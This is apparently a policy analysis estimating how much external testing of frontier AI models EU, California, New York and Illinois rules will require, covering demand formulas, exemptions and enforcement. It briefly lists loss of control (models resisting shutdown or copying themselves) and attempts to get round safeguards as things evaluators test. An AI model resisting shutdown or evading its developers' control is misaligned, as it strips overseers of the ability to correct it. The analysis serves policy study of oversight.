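# Projected demand for external frontier model evaluations under EU and US rules

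## What external evaluations are and how demand for them can be counted

An external evaluation of an artificial intelligence model is a test, run by people outside the company that built it, of what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Interest in such tests has grown because the most capable models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and because otherwise only the companies that sell these models check them closely. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules that mention outside assessment. The EU's rules come close to requiring it, while the two state laws only require companies to disclose how much they used it. Nobody can work out how many assessments the rules will generate each year, or whether enough qualified people exist to do them, without first deciding what counts as one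 assessment.

### Frontier models and what evaluators test

A general-purpose AI model is a trained system that can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or analysing images. Companies build products like ChatGPT on such models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests.

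Legislators based the thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps). The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm tied to the most advanced capabilities, once training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in California and New York is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes it as identical in the two laws.

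The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every company following it must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people

To test a model's ability in cyber offence, for example, an evaluator obtains access to the model, ideally to a version without its usual refusals, gives it the software tools a hacker would use, and sets it tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice network. The evaluator then adjusts the prompts, tools and computing budget until the model performs as well as it can. This step, called elicitation, matters because a dangerous model may score low if the test is poorly done. In a test of safeguards, the protections stay on and the evaluator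 tries to get round them. The Code's list of methods also includes question sets, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help.

Under the Code, an outside evaluator qualifies as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not mention fees, so it is unclear what share of its income an evaluator could earn from one developer and still qualify.

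### Internal tests, audits and security reviews

Developers run the same kinds of test themselves, usually with better access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their own systems and outsiders with methodological independence and specialised expertise. It says outside assessment complements internal testing but cannot replace it. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on incentives, because a company that is racing to release a model also decides whether the model is safe enough to release. They point to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. Both sources have a stake, since the Forum represents companies being tested and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations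 that do the testing, but they agree that outsiders add something. The Code adds external evaluations to internal ones, so a company that follows it cannot substitute more in-house testing.

An audit examines a company as a whole, including how it makes decisions and uses models internally, and may or may not include testing a model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Illinois will require this sort of audit under an act its governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's provisions on developers' published safety frameworks,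 according to DLA Piper (2026). Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A developer that releases six models in a year needs one Illinois audit, whereas the number of external evaluations grows with every model and every risk. Adding audits and evaluations together would therefore give a meaningless total, even though they may compete for some of the same experts. California's legislators worried about a shortage of such experts. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis described a proposed annual audit that would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

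A security review checks whether someone could break into the developer's systems and steal the model. It is easy to confuse with a cyber evaluation, which tests whether the model could break into other people's systems. The Code requires a company to attach any available reports from external evaluators and from external security reviewers as separate items in its Model Report, the confidential safety report that it gives the EU's AI Office when it releases a model.

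### The four rules

Four legal instruments matter for the estimate.

- The EU AI Act obliges providers (companies that place a model on the EU market) to evaluate their systemic-risk models, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises it, but leaves open who runs the tests; the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* dates the start of enforcement to August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect.
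- The Code of Practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page describes as a voluntary tool and dates to July 10, 2025, requires its signatories to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search finds nobody qualified.
- California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, without requiring that any did.
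- New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's disclosure wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### One release, four different counts

Suppose a developer releases one new model and two outside organisations assess it. The first covers weapons and manipulation, the second covers cyber offence and loss of control, and each runs three tests per risk. This work could correctly be counted as one model evaluated, two assessments, four risks covered or twelve tests.

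| Unit | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One release | 1 |
| Model–risk pair | One model assessed for one risk | 4 |
| Engagement | One outside organisation's work on one model | 2 |
| Test | One experiment, question set or exercise | 12 |

The Code's duty applies to each model–risk pair, because the Code calls for external evaluation "with regards to the systemic risk" and exempts safer models risk by risk. A new model might need outside testing for cyber offence but not for weapons. The engagement is the natural unit for measuring supply, since a testing organisation signs a contract, obtains access and assigns staff once for each model. Disclosure under the state laws applies to each release. The number of tests is close to useless for measuring demand, because an evaluator can split or merge tests without changing the work.

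Counting models requires care because a single model may exist in many versions, with different tools or safeguards, as the Code's glossary notes. The Code also allows a company to cover several models in one Model Report, so a count of reports could be lower than a count of models.

### The demand formula

Annual demand is a product of four quantities:

**D = P × R × K × E**

P is the number of providers subject to the duty. R is the average number of releases and major updates per provider in a year, excluding any that the Code exempts from outside assessment on every risk. K is the average number of risks per release that still need outside assessment. E is the average number of evaluators per risk. D is then the total number of assessments in a year, where each assessment is one evaluator assessing one model for one risk.

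In the example above, P and R are 1, K is 4 and E is 1, so D is 4. Dividing D by C, the average number of risks that one organisation covers when it works on a model, gives the number of engagements. Here C is 2, so there are two engagements. If both organisations had examined all four risks, E would be 2 and D would be 8. The work would have roughly doubled, but three of the four counts in the table would have stayed at one model, four pairs and two engagements.

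The multiplication is exact only if R is averaged over providers, K over releases, and E over model–risk pairs. Suppose one provider has five releases a year and three evaluators per risk, and another has one release and one evaluator per risk. With four risks per release, the true total is 60 + 4 = 64. Averaging both releases and evaluators across the two providers (three releases, two evaluators) gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48, which is a quarter too low. This method underestimates the total whenever the providers that release most often also hire the most evaluators per risk.

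The Code's two exemptions should be counted differently. A model that is no riskier than one already assessed doesn't need outside testing on that risk, so it lowers K, or drops out of R if the Code exempts it on every risk. When a search for evaluators fails, the model still needs testing, so D should include it. Excluding these cases would make demand appear smaller when evaluators are scarcer, hiding the shortage that the comparison with capacity is meant to reveal.

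The formula also leaves out testing that outside researchers choose to do. The Code requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, again with an exception for safer models. These evaluators decide how much to test, so multiplying releases by risks cannot predict how much work they will do.

### Compelled, induced and voluntary demand

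Compelled demand is the part of outside testing that companies must commission to comply with a rule. Almost all of it now comes from the EU Code, though "compelled" is a slightly strong word because signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, many companies sign because regulators will presume that a signatory that keeps to the Code complies with the AI Act, while other providers must prove compliance in some other way. A company that has signed the Code and relies on it takes on the Code's external evaluation duty.

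Disclosure rules produce induced demand. *California SB 53* (2025), the enacted text reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer in California to publish a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can comply by reporting that none were, but would be uncomfortable doing so when a competitor lists outside testers. The law firm Davis Polk advises companies to use third-party assessment "where appropriate" to make their position more defensible across the various state laws. Such advice shows how disclosure rules could induce demand, but not how much. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar developers with and without the disclosure duty, or the same developers before and after it.

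Voluntary demand is testing that would happen without a legal requirement. It clearly exists, because the British and American government institutes were testing unreleased models, by agreement with developers, before either state law took effect. Developers may want expertise in biology or hacking that they lack, or a credible result to show customers.

One engagement can belong to all three kinds. A laboratory that already hires an outside team to test for cyber offence may use the result to satisfy the Code and mention it in its California disclosure. Adding up separate estimates for the EU, California and New York would count that engagement three times. To judge what the rules have changed, one would subtract the testing that would have happened without them. That testing still counts when judging whether enough testers exist, because a voluntary engagement occupies the same staff as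 a compulsory one.

### Evidence for each term

Legal texts define all four terms and set a starting value for K, since the Code names four risks and directs signatories to look for others. Estimating P requires other sources. The European Commission publishes a list of signatories, but it includes small firms alongside companies such as Google and OpenAI, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to only a small number of providers. Narrowing down P therefore requires counts and forecasts of models above the compute thresholds.

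Release records and the same model counts provide evidence on R, but with a serious gap. The Code does not require a public summary of the Model Report for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, so outsiders may never learn how often companies claim that exemption. For now, any figure for the exempt share is an assumption. System cards provide evidence on K and E in practice. In these public documents, developers describe a new model and its safety tests, often naming the outside testers and the risks they examined. Testers' accounts of their projects provide evidence on C and, together with staffing records, show how many engagements an organisation can complete in a year.

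## What the EU rules require, and how often

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate each systemic-risk model with standardised, state-of-the-art tools and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. Neither duty mentions an outside evaluator or sets how often providers must carry it out.

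The Act mentions external evaluators only in a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that providers should evaluate models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and test them "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A provider can satisfy that wording by doing all its testing in-house. Read alone, the Act therefore supports a projection of at least one round of testing per model and no external evaluations.

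The AI Office now reads the Act more broadly. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* called the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It based this on Article 55(1)(b), the general duty to assess and mitigate those risks. A court could reject this interpretation. The interpretation matters mainly for companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, because signatories face an explicit requirement.

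### External evaluation for each risk

The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which the Act did not provide for (The Decoder, *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*). Appendix 3.5 of the final Code's Safety and Security chapter requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for each systemic risk, subject to two exemptions (European Commission, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

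K is at least four because signatories must treat the four specified risks as present in every systemic-risk model. The Code also lists areas in which to look for further risks, from major accidents to privacy and democratic processes. Each further risk a signatory identifies needs its own external evaluation.

The four risks require different skills to evaluate. Loss of control covers models that resist shutdown, copy themselves or build other AI systems without supervision. Harmful manipulation covers persuasion aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially over long conversations. To qualify, an evaluator needs "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk", experience in testing models, suitable information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. A team qualified to test for cyber offence would not automatically qualify to test for biological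 weapons risk, so a provider may need several organisations to evaluate one model.

The glossary's definition of "independent external" covers individuals and organisations that do not depend on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It does not exclude government bodies. If the UK AI Security Institute meets the other conditions, a test it already runs by agreement with a developer could also count under the Code. The rule would then add less new work than the number of model–risk pairs suggests.

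The external evaluation duty is part of the Code's full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process ("full assessment"). Signatories must also run lighter checks, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life, but these need not meet the standards of Appendix 3 and so create no demand for external evaluators.

### When a full assessment falls due

Signatories must complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market. Measure 7.6 then determines when they must repeat it. They must update the Model Report, and redo the assessment behind it, whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

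- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training or new tools
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate

When a provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

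A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer on every risk.

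An upgrade requires a new assessment if the change is material, but the six-month exception applies only if nothing has changed at all. A provider that improves a model in many small steps could therefore have to provide an update even if no single step was material.

Suppose a provider releases its most capable model in January, ships a material upgrade in April, makes small changes until the autumn and releases a successor the following January. It could need full assessments before the January release, before the April upgrade and in October, six months after the April report. With four risks to assess, that is up to 12 model–risk pairs in a year from a single model. If the provider had left the model unchanged after January, the total would be four. A provider that releases a new top model every four months also reaches 12, but the six-month rule hardly affects it, because each model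 has probably left the top group before its update is due.

The first provider may need far fewer than 12 external evaluations. Signatories do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so an upgrade that only improves programming might leave the weapons results valid. The glossary also treats each side of a comparison between models as a single version, so a provider could argue that an upgraded model can qualify as similarly safe by comparison with its own earlier version. If the AI Office accepts that argument, the provider could skip the whole October round. Adding two extra rounds a year for every top model would therefore probably overstate demand, even though R includes major updates.

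### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

A signatory that wants to use this exemption must compare its new model with a "safe reference model". This must be either a model that was on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025, or one that has since passed a full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

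The new model qualifies on a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards or access to tools, that would materially increase the risk.

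A provider might launch a large, a medium and a small model together, with the large one being its most capable yet. Three models and four risks make 12 model-risk pairs. The large model cannot qualify, because it outscores every earlier model that the provider could use as a reference. A competitor may have a stronger model, but the provider would rarely know enough about it to use it as a reference. The Code presumes that a signatory knows enough about another company's model only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

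The large model therefore needs outside testing on all four risks. Once it has passed and the AI Office has its report, it can serve as the reference for the other two. If they score no higher on the relevant benchmarks and have equally good safeguards, neither needs an outside evaluator. The launch then generates four pairs instead of 12.

Small changes to the example alter the total, as these illustrative counts show.

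| Situation | Large | Medium | Small | Pairs needing outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both smaller models qualify on every risk | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The medium model is tuned for programming and beats the large one at hacking | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Anyone can download the small model and remove its safeguards, which raises the weapons and cyber risks | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Neither smaller model qualifies on any risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

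Assuming four external evaluations per release would make the estimate for the first case wrong by a factor of three. An estimate that counts only each provider's top model would miss the evaluation work in the second and third cases.

Strictly, a new top model fails to qualify for this exemption from outside testing only on risks where it has advanced. If it writes much better code but is no more persuasive than its predecessor, it could be exempt for harmful manipulation but still need outside testing for cyber offence. The provider first judges whether the model qualifies, using benchmarks it runs itself, and must justify the result to the AI Office in the Model Report. The Code gives no figure for a "minor" gain. A provider with frequent releases could describe each gain as minor, although the Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty.

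The exemption can also lapse. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. In the first row of the table, a serious problem with the large model could require eight more external evaluations within six months. An estimate based only on release dates would miss this demand, which would probably come when the provider also needed evaluators to reassess the large model.

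### The exemption when a search finds nobody

A signatory may also go without an external evaluation if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite "early search efforts" and promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days, or about four weeks. Other kinds of search could count, and the Code does not define "early". A call that opened only four weeks before launch would leave no time for testing, and the Code considers at least 20 business days suitable for testing in most cases. A four-week call followed by testing of that length would take at least eight weeks, plus any time needed for contracts.

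Failing to find an outside evaluator does not block the release. The signatory must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and if no outside evaluator took part, it must explain in the Model Report why an exemption applied. In principle, the uncertainty could make a borderline model's risks unacceptable, and the signatory would then have to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. But the signatory sets its own acceptance criteria, and the Code does not specify how much weight to give the missing evaluation.

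The reporting rule seems to have a gap. The Code requires a signatory to explain a failed search for evaluators when "no independent external evaluator was involved". If a signatory found an evaluator for cyber offence but none for the other three risks, the rule, read literally, would not require it to explain those three failed searches, although the AI Office could ask.

The Code does not specify what fee, contract terms or publication rights a provider must offer in its call. A provider could therefore advertise on terms that good evaluators would refuse, then report that it found nobody. The AI Office could object that this was not a genuine search, because signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating risk. Smaller companies get no separate exemption, but they may ask the AI Office for support or resources.

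Because of this exemption, the Code can never require more external evaluations than the available qualified evaluators can do, so D has to include failed searches for evaluators.

### Access after release, and security reviews

Under Measure 3.5, the free access that signatories give outside evaluators after release must include the most capable model version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also share any available chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

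Signatories must publish criteria for choosing among applicants and may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules. In most cases they cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. These protections probably make outside research more attractive. Experts who study released models for free could then have less time for paid pre-release testing.

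The total can exclude the security reviews in Appendix 4.5 because signatories need "regular independent external security reviews" only if their own expertise is inadequate, and the Code doesn't define "regular". Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They may do this themselves, so the EU has no equivalent of the annual outside audit in Illinois.

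### Signatories, non-signatories and older models

As of April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the external evaluation duty. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. Most of the 28 probably have no systemic-risk model, so they would not count towards P.

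Companies that haven't signed must show compliance through what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "alternative adequate means". The relevant provision, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, doesn't list any such means and leaves the Commission to assess them. A non-signatory could argue that thorough internal testing is enough, since Recital 114 allows for internal testing. The AI Office could reply that assessing risk properly includes external evaluation, as its October statement suggests. Until the Commission decides a case, an estimate of demand should include non-signatories as a separate, less certain group.

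Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site. The law firm Simmons & Simmons (*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*) explains that modified versions also get this later deadline if they too were on the market before the cut-off. If both the original and the modified version came later, neither gets it. It is less clear which date applies in the common case where someone modifies an older model after the cut-off.

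The 2027 deadline should not cause a rush for evaluators. By then, providers will have withdrawn many of the older models it covers, and most of the rest will be weaker than newer models that have passed a full assessment. These weaker models should therefore qualify as similarly safe or safer on most risks if their safeguards are no worse.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

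The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is right, the Office also judges companies that refused to sign the Code against it, and more of them may hire outside evaluators.

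Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wants to know how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. She did not name the providers that received the Commission's request, but said some did not get one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

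These questions suggest that the Office takes external evaluation seriously, but a request for information does not require a provider to have its model tested. It would be stronger evidence if the Office decided that a provider had not searched adequately for external evaluators or had wrongly treated a model as similarly safe. Such a decision would discourage other providers from relying on the exemptions, so demand would rise without any change to the rules.

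### Evaluations that the AI Office runs itself

The AI Office can also commission tests. Under Article 92 of the Act, it may evaluate a model either to check whether the provider complies with the Act, when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work (European Commission, *Article 92*).

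The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters, and can require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the test. To find experts, the Commission can issue a public call and keep a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary procurement.

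Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to, so there is no set frequency. The number of evaluations will depend on the Office's budget and priorities, and on how often it finds providers' documents insufficient. An estimate has to add these evaluations to the formula's total.

It is also unclear when the Commission can evaluate a model. Stan writes that it can do so before release, but the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The power is therefore clearer for models already on the market, and the Office's evaluations of those models would compete less directly with the rush of testing before a launch.

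Providers and the Commission could still compete for the same people, and the independence rules may make this worse. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify anyone, but an organisation that relies on evaluations under the Code for its income will have many to declare. Evaluators under the Code and Commission-appointed experts also have separate entry requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a July workshop on evaluators' qualifications excluded experts appointed under Article 92 from its scope. If the Commission interprets independence strictly, it will need people who do not work for providers, and adding up everyone qualified for either role would overstate the number available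 for each.

### Embedded evaluations

The AI Office is also considering a form of assessment that is not tied to model releases. On November 27, 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a similar approach using public officials, with EU safety teams working inside the laboratories.

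Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses internally but has not released. The Code requires a full assessment before a model reaches the market, so these internal models may not be assessed, or may be assessed only months after staff start using them. Embedded evaluators could also look into incidents and monitoring systems, which an outside team with a few weeks' access to one model would struggle to do.

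Embedded evaluators would also change how demand should be counted. Placing two evaluators inside each of five companies for a year would require ten full-time people, whether those companies released five models or fifty. The Commission has not decided whether embedded work should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. It is also asking whether evaluators should rotate between companies or observe a cooling-off period. Both safeguards would protect independence but require a larger pool of people for the same amount of work.

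No rule currently requires embedded evaluations. They could become expected without a change in the law, because the Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" and the workshop is meant to gather opinions on what state-of-the-art embedded evaluation involves. The most reasonable assumption for 2027 is a few voluntary arrangements, and a larger programme is possible in later years.

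### What the legal text leaves open

The Code does not state how many evaluators are enough. Appendix 3.5 refers to "evaluators" in the plural, which could mean at least two for each risk or could be ordinary drafting. The reporting rules suggest that one is enough, since they apply if "at least one independent external evaluator was involved" and call for an explanation of the signatory's "choice of evaluator". One evaluator per risk is therefore the safer starting value for E. A second evaluator for every risk would double the number of assessments, as would doubling the number of models.

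The text is just as vague about how thorough an evaluation must be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. Martino Lena adds that providers need not separately disclose their judgements about what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. A week of testing with limited access and three months with deep access would each count as one evaluation, though the second would take up far more of the time of scarce staff.

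## What the California and New York laws require

A large AI developer can release a model without outside testing and still comply with California's and New York's safety laws, as long as it discloses that fact. Each law requires the developer to publish a safety framework, plus a report for each new model, and both documents must cover any use of outside evaluators. The laws therefore add nothing to compelled demand, though they may add some induced demand.

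### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), all training computation counts towards the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and other material changes. When a developer builds a new version on an old base model, the count starts from the old model's total, so new versions of a frontier model are also frontier models. A company that only adapts someone else's model appears not to be covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation.

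The main duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, but does not have to disclose anything about outside evaluators. A start-up could therefore train a very large model with investors' money and not have to make that disclosure until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

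SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
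- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The state laws cover risks that overlap with three of the four named in the EU's Code. They omit the fourth, harmful manipulation of large populations, so they give developers little reason to commission outside tests of it.

### The published framework

The safety framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including internal governance and protecting the model from theft. Another is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards.

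SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but this is a weak basis for arguing that they must use any. The law separately requires them to report the "extent" of outside involvement, which can be zero. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a later version of the bill, developers only had to state "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Legislators also removed an explicit audit duty from the bill, and courts are often reluctant to read a deleted provision back into a law.

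The framework can still create a duty to use outside testers, because a developer must comply with what it publishes. If a company writes that an outside team will test every new model for cyber offence, skipping the test breaks the law. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the revenue threshold. A promise to use outside testers "where appropriate" would leave almost nothing to enforce, so developers have an incentive to write vaguely. A developer can also drop a promise by changing its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

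### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. The developer can put this information in a system card.

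Each developer decides what counts as a substantial modification and must cover this in its framework, so two companies with the same release schedule could publish different numbers of reports. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a developer can offer early access without having to publish anything sooner.

A developer does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The summary need not mention outside evaluators.

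SB 53 does not define a third-party evaluator. A developer could plausibly list a customer who briefly tried the model, whereas the Code requires evaluators to have expertise, security and independence. SB 53 limits exaggeration by banning materially misleading statements about risk management, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions, so readers may learn that outsiders tested a model without learning much about what they did.

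### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment of March 27, 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with a close copy of California's law.

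The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* substitutes that date for the original one, the ninetieth day after enactment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the same date, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, which conflicts with the statute.

The amended New York Act has no compute-cost condition and sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people, as California does. One list of large frontier developers should therefore work for both states, apart from any company whose models have no connection with New York. Levi and colleagues incorrectly write that New York counts only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and sets the casualty threshold at 100 people.

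Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brought the Act closer to California's law but left notable differences. The framework and reporting duties differ only slightly. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, including the use of third parties. This gives officials better grounds to reject a one-line answer, but a developer could still comply by explaining in detail why it uses no third parties. The clause on the extent of third-party involvement in each model's assessment is identical in both laws. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

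New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. The office may make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring external evaluation would probably exceed this power, because no provision of the Act requires such testing. A rule requiring developers to name their evaluators and state which risks the evaluators tested, for how long and with what access, looks much safer legally. It would help readers compare reports and notice poor testing.

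Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, and the office must also publish a list of those that have filed. The list could replace outside estimates of how many companies the two laws cover. From January 2028, the office must report annually and may recommend changes to the Act.

### The audits that legislators dropped

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people would use them in risky settings.

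In July 2025, SB 53 was amended to include a weaker audit duty that would not start until 2030. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), from late August, still lists section 22757.14 of the bill as "Independent third-party audit requirements". In the version Newsom signed on September 29, that section covers an annual review of the law's definitions.

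It is less clear when New York dropped its audit duty. An early bill text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, mentions an "audit report". Summaries of later versions differ. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) lists an annual review of the developer's safety protocol, which a company could presumably conduct itself, while JD Supra lists audits among the Act's obligations for large developers. The difference no longer matters in practice, because the March 2026 amendment replaced the article and contains no audit duty.

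Supporters of audits argue that disclosure has limited use if nobody can check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which called transparency alone "insufficient" and cited tobacco companies that had distorted public understanding despite the evidence. The group warns that, without robust verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The argument is strong because SB 53 depends on companies following their own frameworks, and outsiders can rarely see whether they do. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes a similar complaint about New York's law and calls for mandatory independent assessment.

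The argument against early audits was partly that there were too few auditors, and a California State Assembly committee chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. A shortage is a reason to phase audits in, but a weak one for dropping them, since few firms will train auditors for a market that may never exist. Hochul's objection about specificity concerned the whole New York bill, but it applies well to audits. If a law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, an auditor may certify that a company followed a weak framework.

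### What an annual audit would have added

An annual audit duty would have required one audit a year for each large frontier developer. If five to ten companies qualify, which is only a working assumption, the duty would have added five to ten audits a year.

Illinois has since enacted a similar duty, which starts in 2028. The table shows the number of developers multiplied by the years of auditing under each measure through 2030, assuming that every measure covers the same companies and that their number stays constant.

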